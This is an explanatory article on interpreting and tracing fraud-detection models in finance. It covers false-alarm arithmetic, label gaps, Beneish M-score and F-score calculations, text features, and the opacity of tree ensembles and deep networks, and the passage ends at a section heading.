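# Explaining and Tracing Machine Decisions in Financial Fraud Detection

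## Fraud classifiers and the people who must answer for them

Financial fraud detection means finding the few falsified accounts or payments among a great many. Accountants and banks long relied on checklists and hand-written rules. They now also use statistical models that learn from past cases and score how suspicious each new case looks. A person still has to decide whether to question a finance director, open an investigation or block a card, and may have to defend that decision much later to people who never saw the model. Many of these models give no reason for their scores, which makes the decision harder to defend.

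### Two kinds of fraud

Financial statement fraud is the deliberate misstatement of a company's published accounts. Managers may overstate assets or leave out expenses. Researchers usually study it by firm-year, which is one company's annual report for a given year. Their models use figures from the accounts, ratios such as debt to equity and sales to total assets, and sometimes management's written discussion of the results. Cases are few but large, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, use an earlier estimate that a company loses about 25% of its equity value when a fraud comes to light.

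Auditors look for the same fraud in journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's books. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 240 requires them to test these entries. One client's ledger for one year can hold hundreds of thousands of postings, and an audit team can examine only a few in detail (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026, *Machine learning for journal entry testing*). A model therefore ranks the entries, and the auditor works down from the top.

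Transaction fraud covers fraudulent payments, purchases and transfers, and banks and card companies judge each transaction separately. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a typical system, modelled on the one their industrial partner used. The terminal checks the PIN and the balance, then blocking rules stop payments that look plainly fraudulent. Once a payment has gone through, the system compares it with the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the places of recent purchases. It then scores the payment using both rules that investigators wrote by hand and a statistical model trained on past transactions. A rule might, for example, give a score of 0.95 to a purchase made on a different continent less than an hour after the last one. The highest scores become alerts, and investigators telephone the cardholders to find out whether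 the payments were genuine.

These cases are small and very numerous. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made in 2024 with cards from the European Economic Area were fraudulent, with an average loss of around 76 euros. All payment fraud in the area came to 4.2 billion euros. Customers bore 38% of the losses on cards and about 85% of those on credit transfers, so a missed fraud often costs the customer rather than the bank.

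### Scores, thresholds and the main kinds of model

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes, here fraud and not fraud. Its developers fit it to past cases, using facts about each case, called features, and the recorded answer, called the label. The classifier then gives each new case a score, often between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the case resembles past frauds. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of fraud. Cases that score above a threshold are flagged, and people usually choose that threshold by considering how many flags their staff can handle.

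The simplest classifier in common use is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a score. For example, it might check whether receivables grew much faster than sales and, if they did, whether the company issued shares that year. A random forest builds hundreds of these trees, each on a random part of the data, and averages their outputs. A boosted ensemble also combines many trees, but the algorithm builds them one after another and focuses each new tree on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used programs of this type.

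A deep network passes the features through many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the millions, until the final score fits the labels. A person can follow one small tree from top to bottom, but not hundreds of trees or millions of weights.

Journal entries are a special case because auditors almost never have labels for them. They usually use an anomaly detector, which learns the ledger's regular patterns and scores how far each entry departs from them, though an unusual entry may be legitimate.

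### Why most alarms are false

Fraud is rare, which limits how useful a flag can be. *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (Walker, 2021) re-examined the best-known American dataset, which covers 146,045 firm-years from 1991 to 2014. Only 964 of them (0.7%) are labeled as fraud.

Imagine a model that catches 80% of the labelled frauds and wrongly flags only 5% of the other firm-years. Both rates look respectable. Applied to the whole dataset, the model would produce these counts:

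| | Labelled fraud | Not labelled fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 771 | 7,254 | 8,025 |
| Not flagged | 193 | 137,827 | 138,020 |
| Total | 964 | 145,081 | 146,045 |

Of the 8,025 flags, 771 are correct, which gives the model a precision of 9.6%. Its recall, or sensitivity, is the share of frauds it catches, here 80%. Accuracy, the share of all cases the model classifies correctly, is not useful here, because the model scores 95% while one that never flagged anybody would score 99.3%.

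The same arithmetic works for any fraud rate. If *r* is the share of cases that are fraudulent, *s* the recall and *f* the share of honest cases that the model flags, then

precision = (*r* × *s*) / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

When *r* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny as well. For half its flags to be correct in the example, the model could flag no more than about 0.5% of honest firm-years while still catching 80% of the frauds. At the European card fraud rate of 0.015%, the original model would raise around 400 false alarms for every real fraud. Real tests have produced figures of that order. In one comparison in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence to interpret supervised ensemble learning models*, logistic regression caught 70% of the fraudulent card transactions with a precision of 0.23%, or about 437 false alarms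 for each fraud caught. XGBoost raised about 49.

*Financial misstatement detection* (Zavitsanos, Spyropoulou and colleagues, 2021) found that much of the earlier research on company accounts tested models on samples with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest companies. This hides the problem, because the same model from the table would have a precision of 94% on such a sample.

Ranking measures can also make a model look more useful than it is. Yang Bao, Bin Ke and three co-authors, who built the American dataset, trained a boosted ensemble called RUSBoost, which randomly discards honest cases during training to offset the imbalance. They summarise the work in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection*. The model reached an AUC of 0.725, which means it ranks a randomly chosen fraudulent firm-year above a randomly chosen honest one 72.5% of the time,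 against 50% for guessing. They also looked at only the top 1% of scores in each year, since no regulator could investigate more. Over the test years 2003 to 2008, 16 of the flagged firm-years were labelled frauds, a precision of 4.5%. Walker disputes even that figure because of the way the dataset labels frauds that last several years. If the figure is right, the model does several times better than chance but still raises about 21 false alarms for each hit.

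Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may ignore further alerts when too many turn out to be false. They therefore judge a model by its alert precision, the share of frauds among the few cases investigators can check in a day.

### What the labels record

Labels are only evidence of fraud, though the discussion so far has treated them as the truth. In research on company accounts, the usual label is an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release (AAER), a notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes when it takes action over alleged accounting or auditing misconduct. According to *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), an AAER typically names the party under investigation, the period, the accounting treatment, the financial effect and the outcome, so researchers can match a case to the company's original and corrected filings. AAERs are good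 evidence about the cases they cover, but they are hard to use. When Liu, He and colleagues tested GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen language models on such material, the models still struggled to connect the figures, the wording and the method of the fraud.

The SEC's list is weakest in its coverage, because the agency does not have the budget to pursue every fraud, and it does not present the list as complete. Dyck and colleagues report that between 2001 and 2014 the SEC issued on average 54 AAERs a year, while investors filed 220 securities class actions. Companies typically neither admit nor deny the allegations, so a positive label does not prove that anyone intended to deceive.

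To estimate how much fraud stays hidden, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. About a fifth of large listed companies had to find a new auditor, and the press and short-sellers were watching them closely. The researchers compared how often frauds that had begun earlier came to light at these companies and at other auditors' clients. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, the ratio of the two rates gives the share of frauds that comes to light in normal times. They support this assumption with earlier studies that found no difference in audit quality. Their best estimate of the share is one third, or 52% for misconduct that ends in an AAER. Both figures are more likely too high than too low, because the extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds.

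They also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. This figure covers only large companies and includes cases with no false accounting, such as a firm that fails to tell shareholders about its price-fixing. The difference between it and the 0.7% in the American dataset is therefore not a measure of undetected accounting fraud.

Late labels are also a problem. Zavitsanos and colleagues note that misstatements come to light two to three years after they occur, on average. Using a database that gives the date of each correction, they relabelled as honest every misstatement in the training data that would not yet have come to light at the time of the test. This changed the labels of almost 40% of the positive examples, and the performance of their text-based model dropped sharply.

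West and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Mining Financial Statement Fraud*, observe that researchers use companies with no evidence of fraud as their honest examples, which does not guarantee that those companies are honest. Some "false" alarms must therefore be real frauds that nobody has caught. If the true number of frauds were about double the labelled number, as the 52% suggests, the precision of the model in the table would rise to about 17%, which is still five false alarms for each fraud it flags.

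Payment labels have gaps of a different kind, some of which the fraud system itself creates. Gaurav Dhama of Mastercard describes how labels are lost in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (2026). When a bank declines a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. If a fraudulent payment goes through, the cardholder may not notice, or the bank may absorb the loss without reporting it. Reports may arrive after training, and some are wrong, as when a customer forgets a purchase and disputes it. In an invented but plausible illustration, only about 2,300 of 10,000 frauds are labelled correctly. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, every payment that no one disputes within a set period, such as a month, enters the training data as genuine.

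A high score means a case resembles the frauds that somebody found and reported. Anyone who relies on the score needs to know this as much as which features raised it.

### Who needs an account of a flag

In an invented example, an employee books 480,000 euros of revenue on the last working day of the year to an account the company has never used, and a detector ranks the journal entry seventh out of 280,000.

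To decide what to do next, the auditor needs to know what is unusual about the entry, because an unused account raises different questions from an odd amount or a late date. The auditor also needs to know what the ranking leaves out. Gronewald and colleagues planted five types of anomaly in a real ledger of about that size. Three detectors each put on average 98 planted anomalies among the top 100 entries, but at least 95.8 of these were postings to never-used accounts. An auditor who worked through the list would have had a high hit rate but found very few anomalies of the other four types, although ISA 330 calls for a response to each risk that the auditor has identified.

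A bank's model validator, who checks models independently of the people who build them, cares less about any single flag than about the model's flags overall. The validator asks which features drive the scores, whether they make sense, and whether performance will last once fraudsters change their methods. A supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, wants evidence that the bank understands and controls its models, including those bought from vendors. A court examines a single case, perhaps years later, and must establish what the model produced, what the people involved knew and what they did about it. The bank may have retrained the model many times by then.

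The customers and companies that a classifier flags have the most practical need for an explanation. A customer whose card stops working abroad wants to know what went wrong and how to correct it. A company facing questions about its revenue needs to know which entry is at issue so that it can produce the contract.

Three different things can go by the name of an explanation here, and the entry for 480,000 euros shows how they differ:

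- An **interpretable model** is one whose own computation a competent person can read and follow, such as a short points system in which the auditor sees that the entry gained three points for the unused account and two for the date.
- A **post hoc explanation** is an account that a separate method produces after the model has given its score, for example an estimate that the unused account contributed 60% of the entry's score.
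- **Traceability** is the possibility of reconstructing from records how the entry came to be seventh and what followed: which version of the model ran, on which data and settings, who reviewed the entry and what they decided.

An audit firm can have any one of these without the others. A complete log may show that version 4.2 ranked the entry and that a named auditor cleared it the next morning, but not why the score was high. A points system that anyone can read is little use to a court if nobody kept the version that was running when the entry was scored.

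## What ratio formulas and text measures explain

Since the 1990s, researchers who study company accounts have had formulas that work much like a readable points system. Each formula takes a few figures from the annual report, and all its weights are published. The formulas are therefore a good test of how much a reader can learn about a flag when the whole model is visible.

### The M-score worked through

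The best known of these formulas is the M-score, which Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, developed as a warning sign of manipulated profits. According to *Predicting financial statement manipulation in South Africa* (2023), Beneish compared 74 American companies that had manipulated their earnings with 2,332 others from the same industries and years. With the terms in order of their weights, the formula is

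M = 4.679 × TATA + 0.92 × DSRI + 0.892 × SGI + 0.528 × GMI + 0.404 × AQI + 0.115 × DEPI − 0.172 × SGAI − 0.327 × LVGI − 4.84.

Seven of the eight inputs are indices that compare this year with last year and equal 1 when nothing has changed. The eighth, TATA, measures accruals, the part of profit that the company has booked but not received in cash. The accounts below, from an invented company, show how the formula works.

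| Million euros | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 400 | 500 |
| Cost of goods sold | 240 | 310 |
| Selling and administrative expenses | 80 | 95 |
| Receivables (unpaid customer bills) | 60 | 100 |
| Total assets | 500 | 600 |
| Property, plant and equipment | 200 | 220 |
| Assets other than these and current assets | 100 | 132 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 22 |
| Current liabilities and long-term debt | 250 | 300 |
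| Profit from continuing operations | | 42 |
| Cash flow from operations | | 12 |

The last column of the next table compares each term with the same term for a company whose indices all equal 1 and whose accruals are zero.

| Ratio | What it measures | Value | Weight × value | Difference from an unchanged company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRI | Receivables / sales, this year over last | 1.33 | 1.227 | +0.307 |
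| GMI | Gross margin, last year over this | 1.05 | 0.556 | +0.028 |
| AQI | Share of other assets in total assets, this year over last | 1.10 | 0.444 | +0.040 |
| SGI | Sales, this year over last | 1.25 | 1.115 | +0.223 |
| DEPI | Depreciation rate, last year over this | 1.00 | 0.115 | 0 |
| SGAI | Selling and administrative expenses / sales, this year over last | 0.95 | −0.163 | +0.009 |
| TATA | (Profit − cash flow) / total assets | 0.05 | 0.234 | +0.234 |
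| LVGI | Liabilities / total assets, this year over last | 1.00 | −0.327 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −4.840 | |
| **M-score** | | | **−1.64** | |

Scores above the usual cut-off of −1.78 count as likely manipulation, so this company is flagged. The M-score comes from a probit model, so the normal distribution converts it into a probability, which is about 5% here and 3.75% at the cut-off. These probabilities apply to a sample like Beneish's, in which about 3% of companies were manipulators, and would be too high for a market where manipulation is rarer.

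Beneish derived several cut-offs from the relative cost of missing a manipulator and raising a false alarm. The cut-off of −1.78 applies when a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. An auditor who put the ratio at 10 would use −1.49 and would not flag the company.

Even in a simple sum like this, the size of a contribution depends on what it is compared with. If a contribution is measured as weight times value, sales growth contributes almost five times as much as accruals. But a company in which nothing changed would also get 0.892 points for sales growth, and its total score would be −2.48. Compared with that company, accruals contribute slightly more than sales growth.

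Some of the weights also have unexpected signs. CFA Institute (2013) divides the ratios into signals of manipulation, such as receivables and accruals, and signals of a motive for it, such as shrinking margins. It explains that Beneish built each ratio so that a higher value should mean more risk. Yet the fitted weights for administrative expenses and debt are negative, so a company that borrows more gets a lower score. The formula shows that these weights are negative but not why.

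### The F-score and Enron

Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, wanted a score that anyone could calculate for a single company and compare with the whole market. Their F-score, which Walker describes as the previous standard in the field, is a logistic regression. They fitted its basic version to 494 firm-years with overstated earnings and 132,967 others. It has seven inputs:

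- accruals, in a broad measure that includes long-term operating assets;
- the change in receivables;
- the change in inventory;
- the share of "soft" assets, meaning anything other than cash, property, plant and equipment;
- the change in cash sales;
- the change in return on assets;
- whether the company issued shares or debt that year.

The model turns the weighted sum into a probability, and the researchers divide that probability by 0.37%, the average for all firm-years. A score of 1 therefore means average risk, and they call any score above 2.45 high risk.

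Enron's accounts for 2000 give an F-score of 2.76. The largest positive terms in the sum used to calculate it are the share of soft assets (1.58) and the fact that Enron issued securities (1.03), which about 82% of companies do in a given year. Growth in receivables, which an auditor could more easily investigate, adds only 0.44. Across the market, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of soft assets raises the F-score by 0.595, and issuing securities raises it by 0.559. None of the other five inputs changes it by as much as 0.1. A company can have a large share of soft assets and issue securities while keeping accurate accounts.

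### One false sale in seven ratios

Sales appear in four of the eight M-score ratios and total assets in three, so the ratios do not move independently. Suppose that 40 million euros of the invented company's sales never took place, and that the company booked them on credit with no matching costs. Ignoring tax, the score without that entry would have been −2.39, well below the cut-off.

The false entry raises the receivables term by 0.43, the accruals term by 0.32 and the growth term by 0.09. It lowers the asset quality term by 0.03 and the gross margin term by 0.09, the latter because sales without costs improve the margin. Seven of the eight ratios change, two of them in the direction that makes the company look safer. An auditor who read the table line by line might treat receivables, accruals and growth as three separate warnings, although all three come largely from one entry.

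The F-score's inputs overlap more closely, because receivables and inventory are themselves accruals. A new unpaid bill counts twice, with a weight of 0.790 under accruals and 2.518 under receivables. Strictly, the weight on receivables gives the effect of a rise in receivables while total accruals stay the same, which can happen only if some other accrual falls. Any method that divides a score among correlated inputs has the same problem.

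Replacing ratios with raw figures does not remove the problem. The American boosted ensemble described earlier uses 28 amounts taken straight from the accounts, such as sales and receivables. A reviewer can find each amount in the filing more easily than a ratio, but 100 million euros of receivables is hard to interpret without knowing the company's sales.

### Weights that change with the sample

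Published weights depend on the companies and years used to estimate them. Dechow and colleagues refitted the largest version of their model, which adds employee numbers, leases and share returns, to the years up to 1998. The weight on receivables fell from 1.731 to 1.227, while the weight on accruals rose from 0.909 to 1.049. The signs stayed the same, and the researchers consider the model stable. But the explanation for an individual company would change, because the same rise in receivables would add about 30% fewer points to its score.

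Applying a formula in another country is a harder test. *Predicting financial statement manipulation in South Africa* applied the M-score and F-score to 23 manipulated and 2,320 other firm-years between 2006 and 2018. Both had low recall and low precision. Refitting the weights to South African data lowered the M-score's recall by 6.5% on average and slightly improved its precision. It raised the F-score's recall by 58.7%, but false alarms rose by 48.1%. With only 23 positive cases, a few unusual companies can change a weight substantially, so neither set of new weights is very reliable. The study acknowledges that South African regulators may have missed many manipulators.

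The M-score also catches a smaller share of manipulators in the United States than it once did. It caught 76% of manipulators in the data Beneish used to fit it and 56% in the data held back for testing. The South African study cites a later test on American data from 1979 to 2016 in which the score caught only 23%.

Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven fraud models and found that even the best raised more than 100 false alarms for each fraud caught. The Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, nevertheless presents the M-score as accurate and as the most economical choice for investors. Their comparison weighs the benefits of catching frauds against the costs of flagging honest companies, so a model can do best on that measure and still be wrong about almost every company it flags.

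### Honest companies with high scores

Fast growth alone is enough for the M-score to flag a company with honest accounts. If a company's sales rise by 79% and all its other ratios stay the same, its score crosses the −1.78 cut-off. Growth usually raises accruals too. *The effects of firm growth*, by Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, explains that a company with rising sales legitimately needs more working capital, such as stock and credit to customers.

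Some users also choose a lower cut-off. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied the M-score to 25,468 Greek companies for 2011 and 2012 with a cut-off of −2.2, and a third of them scored above it. An unchanged company scores −2.48, so sales growth of 32% is enough to exceed that cut-off. The high share of Greek companies above it may therefore be due more to the choice of cut-off than to their accounting.

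Many false alarms probably point to earnings management, which, unlike fraud, stays within accounting rules. Those rules leave managers some discretion, for instance in estimating how many customers will default, and managers can use it to improve the reported profit. In South Africa, the honest companies that the scores flagged had signs of earnings management at least as strong as those of the manipulators.

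Dechow and colleagues also found that companies that later misstated their accounts already had an average F-score of about 1.5 in the three years before, compared with 1.9 during the misstatement. Managers may have used up their legal discretion before they started to cheat. They may also have been honestly optimistic, built up stock and factories for growth they expected, and started to cheat only when it didn't come. Accruals are high in both cases, so the score cannot distinguish honest optimism from manipulation.

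### Text features from word lists to embeddings

Annual reports also contain many pages of prose. Researchers turn this prose into model inputs in different ways, some of which let a reader check much more than others.

Word lists are the easiest text measures to understand. A program counts how often a document uses words from a fixed list, such as words with a negative tone, and usually divides the count by the document's length. A reviewer can search the filing for each word and repeat the count. Zavitsanos and colleagues mention one study that counted "pleasant words" on the assumption that fraudulent reports use more of them.

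The reviewer can also see when a count is misleading. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026), which aims to identify auditors' critical remarks in Indian audit reports, gives the example of a sentence reporting a loss of 320 lakh rupees (32 million). The sentence is negative in tone but states a financial fact, not a criticism.

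Researchers can give the model every word instead of choosing words in advance. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, is high when a document uses a word often and few other documents use it. Each input is still a word or a pair of words that a reviewer can find on the page. But the datasets that Zavitsanos and colleagues built had on average 3.8 million inputs, so a reviewer who checks the twenty with the largest weights leaves almost all of them unchecked.

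Topic shares give shorter but less direct explanations. A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. One group might contain "lease", "store" and "rent", and the fraud model's input would be that topic's share of a report, such as 12%. A reviewer can read the passages where these words are most frequent and judge whether "shop leases" is a fair name for the topic. But nobody can confirm the 12% by counting words, because a word can belong to several topics, and the share also depends on the other documents in the collection and on how many topics the researcher asked for.

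An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. No single number corresponds to a word or a claim in the filing. A reviewer can find other filings with similar embeddings, or delete a paragraph and see whether the score changes. These checks show how the model behaves, but not whether anything in the text is wrong. Some networks also produce attention weights for words or sentences, which are easy to display beside the text but hard to interpret.

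### What text adds to prediction

Zavitsanos and colleagues compared text with accounting figures on 32,443 American annual reports from 1998 to 2008, about 1% of which contained a known misstatement. One model used 42 financial inputs, including several from the F-score, and another used word counts from management's discussion of the results. They trained the models on three years of reports and tested them on the following year's. If a test year had 50 misstated reports, they counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring reports were misstated.

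Text clearly performed best at first. But when the researchers replaced the whole text with the company's name, the model did almost as well. Misstatements often continue for several years, so a model trained on one false report can recognise the company in the next by its name or products. Once the researchers relabelled the undiscovered misstatements, as described earlier, text, financial figures and the two combined all performed about equally badly. A reviewer could have found the first model's most important words in the filing without learning that they mainly identified a company that had misstated its accounts before.

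Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, studied a similar question using earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. They collected 109 calls from the year before a company announced that investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts. They matched each with two calls from companies that made no such announcement, in the same quarter and nearly always the same industry. Because most restatements correct errors, the study tested whether calls help predict corrections rather than fraud.

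The models had to rank each call above its two controls. Word counts achieved an AUC of 0.628, where guessing gives 0.5. A model that used no transcripts, only public information such as the company's size, age, losses, late filings and changes of auditor, did slightly better, at 0.651. Adding the word counts to this model left its AUC unchanged to three decimal places. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.11, so text may still add a useful gain that the study could not detect. Adding the F-score did not help either.

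Much of the text model's success came from one episode in 2021, when many companies connected with special-purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) restated their accounting for warrants, which are rights to buy shares. A SPAC is a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business. The restatements came around the time of an SEC staff statement on the subject. Without the SPAC-related cases, the model's AUC fell to 0.562, which is no longer clearly better than chance.

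The words most associated with a coming restatement included "investigation" and "audit", but also "cannabis" and "hydrogen". All four are easy to find in a transcript, but the last two only identify a young industry. For companies with earlier calls available, calls from two to three years earlier scored about as high as the call just before the restatement. Efe and colleagues conclude that the text partly reflects lasting differences between companies.

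The results give no clear reason to replace word counts with less readable methods. Embeddings reached 0.583, and a neural network's measure of tone scored 0.454, which is worse than guessing. A large language model reached 0.665 and was the only text-based method with a detectable gain (0.069) over the public information. But it identified the company's exact ticker symbol in 66% of the transcripts, even though the researchers had masked the names. It also came out in 2026, after the restatements, so its training data may have included information about them.

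### From a score to a reason for suspicion

The invented company's customers took an average of 55 days to pay last year and 73 days this year. False sales of 40 million euros would produce exactly that change, and so would genuine sales to a new supermarket chain that insisted on long credit. If the accounts are the same in both cases, the M-score and all its contributions are also the same.

The evidence that would separate the two cases is in the bank statement that shows whether the chain later paid, the delivery notes, and the terms of the contract. Dechow and colleagues read the SEC's enforcement releases and found companies that had given customers a right of return incompatible with a sale, sold to related parties, or forced goods onto customers at the end of a quarter. An auditor can look for each of these in documents. Even then, a wrong entry may be an honest mistake, and proving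 intent takes evidence of what the people involved knew.

A formula can help investigators decide where to look first if investigations are cheap. With an F-score cut-off of 1, they would have to examine 48,621 firm-years to find 339 misstatements, or 143 firm-years per misstatement. Dechow and colleagues calculate that this pays only if a missed misstatement costs more than 143 times as much as an investigation, assuming investigations never fail.

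Readable terms also differ in whether they suggest anything to investigate. With the receivables term, an investigator can check the company's records to find out why customers are paying 18 days later. Terms for sales growth, issued bonds or the word "cannabis" may accurately describe the company whether or not anyone has falsified its accounts. The 0.31 points for slower payment are a reason to look for a side letter that let the supermarket return the goods, and finding one would be a reason to suspect the company.

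## Why random forests and deep networks are opaque

An auditor can check every step of an M-score calculation, even if some of its terms turn out to be poor evidence. Random forests and deep networks often rank cases better, but nobody can work through their calculations by hand, even with the complete program.

### Secrecy, training and size

One reason people may not understand a fraud score is that the model is secret. A vendor may treat its weights as a trade secret, and a bank has good reason not to tell fraudsters which payments it blocks. In *Deep Learning application for fraud detection in financial statements*, Craja, Kim and Lessmann (2020) similarly worry that companies could quickly learn to keep a known list of suspicious words out of their annual reports. Disclosing the model solves the problem of secrecy, and the vendor can limit disclosure to a validator or a court.

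Sometimes a model is opaque because the reader lacks the training to understand it. The M-score is public, but a finance director who has never used a probit model will not know what −1.64 means. A statistician could probably explain it in an hour.

Access to a model's code and the expertise to read it are not enough to explain a score if the calculation is too large to follow or uses quantities that correspond to nothing in accounting. A statistician with the full code of a 500-tree forest can rerun it and confirm a company's score, but cannot explain in a few sentences why the company got that score. A supervisor who obtains a vendor's source code therefore overcomes the secrecy, but perhaps no other obstacle to understanding the model.

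### A forest of three trees

Size can be a problem even in a small forest. The forest below has only three trees, which use three ratios from the M-score: the receivables index, the sales index and accruals. The invented company from the M-score example has values of 1.33, 1.25 and 0.05, and its path through each tree is in bold.

| Tree | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receivables index 1.2 or less | 0.1 |
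| 1 | Receivables index above 1.2, accruals 0.04 or less | 0.3 |
| 1 | **Receivables index above 1.2, accruals above 0.04** | **0.9** |
| 2 | Sales index 1.2 or less | 0.2 |
| 2 | Sales index above 1.2, receivables index 1.3 or less | 0.1 |
| 2 | **Sales index above 1.2, receivables index above 1.3** | **0.6** |
| 3 | Accruals above 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Accruals 0.08 or less, sales index 1.1 or less | 0.1 |
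| 3 | **Accruals 0.08 or less, sales index above 1.1** | **0.3** |

Each tree is easy to read. The forest averages the trees' scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to get 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so it flags the company.

It is harder to say why the model flagged the company. The score would fall to 0.43 if the receivables index were 1.25, to 0.40 if accruals were 0.035, and to 0.47 if the sales index were 1.15. Any one of these small changes would remove the flag, so an auditor could truthfully attribute the flag to receivables, accruals or growth, although only the three actual values together guarantee it.

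Higher sales growth can also raise the forest's score for one company and lower it for another. For this company, cutting the sales index from 1.25 to 1.15 lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.47. For a company with the same accruals and a receivables index of 1.25, the same cut raises the score from 0.43 to 0.47. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Unlike the M-score, the forest has no single weight for sales growth that applies to every company.

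A complete description of the averaged forest would need a table of 27 combinations, because each ratio has two cut-offs and therefore three ranges. That is manageable, but real forests are far larger. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, calculate that 500 boosted trees with six levels of tests amount to 32,000 rules. A single company passes through up to 3,000 tests in such an ensemble. If the trees used only ten cut-offs for each of the 28 amounts in the American dataset, the table would have more than 10^29 cells.

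The extra trees improve prediction. In a survey of household incomes, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko found that a small tree explained 28% of the variation, while the 500-tree ensemble explained 55%. They recall that Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, gave the method an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Analysts can sometimes extract a short list of rules that predicts almost as well, but that list is a different model.

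A computer can run 3,000 tests in an instant, but Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that finding a short reason for the result is hard in general, even for a program. One problem they studied is checking whether a given set of inputs guarantees the flag, whatever values the other inputs take. A program can do this quickly for one tree, but for a voting ensemble of trees the problem is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case and most computer scientists believe there is none. Finding the smallest set of inputs whose change would remove the flag is NP-complete, which is about as hard.

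The problems stay hard even when the trees are limited to a fixed small size, but using only a few trees makes them easier. A single linear model is easy to read, but explaining the combined vote of even two is hard. All these results concern the worst case, so a program may still find an answer quickly for a particular forest.

### What importance rankings leave out

Most random forest programs also rank the inputs by importance. The usual measure is based on how well the tests on each input separate frauds from other cases. For example, a group of 100 reports with ten frauds has an impurity of 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.18, where *p* is the share of frauds. If a test on receivables splits off 20 reports that contain eight of the frauds, the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size, is 0.135, a reduction of 0.045. The program credits this reduction to receivables and adds up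 each input's reductions over every tree, giving more weight to tests that more reports reach.

A feature's total importance describes the whole forest, and the tests that mattered for one company may use quite different features from those that rank highest overall. The total also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers a score. Growth, for example, could rank first in a forest where it raises some scores and lowers others.

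Overlapping inputs distort the ranking further. The change in the number of days customers take to pay is the same figure as the receivables index. If a developer includes both, some trees will use one and some the other, so each will get about half the importance. Receivables may then drop from first place to fourth even though the forest's scores have hardly changed.

The measure also favours inputs with many possible values, which matters a great deal when frauds are rare. Suppose ten reports reach a test deep in a tree and one of them is fraudulent. A ratio made of random numbers has a 20% chance of isolating the fraud perfectly, because the fraud only has to have the highest or lowest value. A random yes-or-no input, such as a coin toss, has a chance of about 0.2%. The ratio will therefore receive a higher importance score, even though both inputs are meaningless.

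An alternative is to shuffle one input's values among companies the forest has not seen and measure how much accuracy falls. This removes most of the importance an input gains from splits that fit the training data by chance. But shuffling sales without also changing receivables creates companies that could not exist, and the forest's scores for them are weak evidence about real ones.

### How a network turns a report into numbers

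A forest at least tests ratios that an accountant knows. A deep network replaces them with quantities of its own. Craja and colleagues built one that combines 47 financial inputs with management's discussion of the results. It processes a report in five steps:

1. The program looks up a ready-made embedding of 300 numbers for each word, in a table built from Google News articles.
2. A type of network called an LSTM goes through each sentence word by word and carries information forward from earlier words. Another does the same from the end of the sentence. Together they give 300 new numbers for each word, which now also depend on the words around it.
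3. An attention mechanism computes a relevance score for each word and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is exp(*score*) divided by the sum of exp(*score*) over the whole sentence, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted sum of the words' numbers represents the sentence.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 with sentences in place of words and ends up with 200 numbers for the whole text.
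5. It joins these 200 numbers to the 47 financial inputs and passes all 247 through a small layer of six units, which leads to a probability of fraud. The model flags any report above 3%.

Nobody decides what the 200 numbers should measure. Training only makes the final score fit the labels, and nothing ties the 57th number to revenue recognition or any other subject. A developer could swap the 57th and 112th numbers, along with their weights, without changing any report's score.

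After the last step, readers can't interpret the financial inputs separately either. Each of the six units combines all 247 numbers nonlinearly, which takes 1,482 weights in total. The effect of higher receivables on the score therefore depends on the other 46 financial inputs and on 200 unnamed numbers.

The network caught 90% of the frauds in the test and wrongly flagged 18% of the non-fraudulent reports. Its AUC was 0.926, compared with 0.861 for a random forest that used only the financial inputs. About one report in six in the sample was fraudulent, but Craja and colleagues put the true ratio at about 1 to 250. At that ratio, the same rates would produce around 50 false alarms for each fraud caught. They also split the reports at random, so reports by one company could be in both the training and the test data. Zavitsanos and colleagues found that a text model can then do well just by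 recognising the company.

### Accounts as a picture

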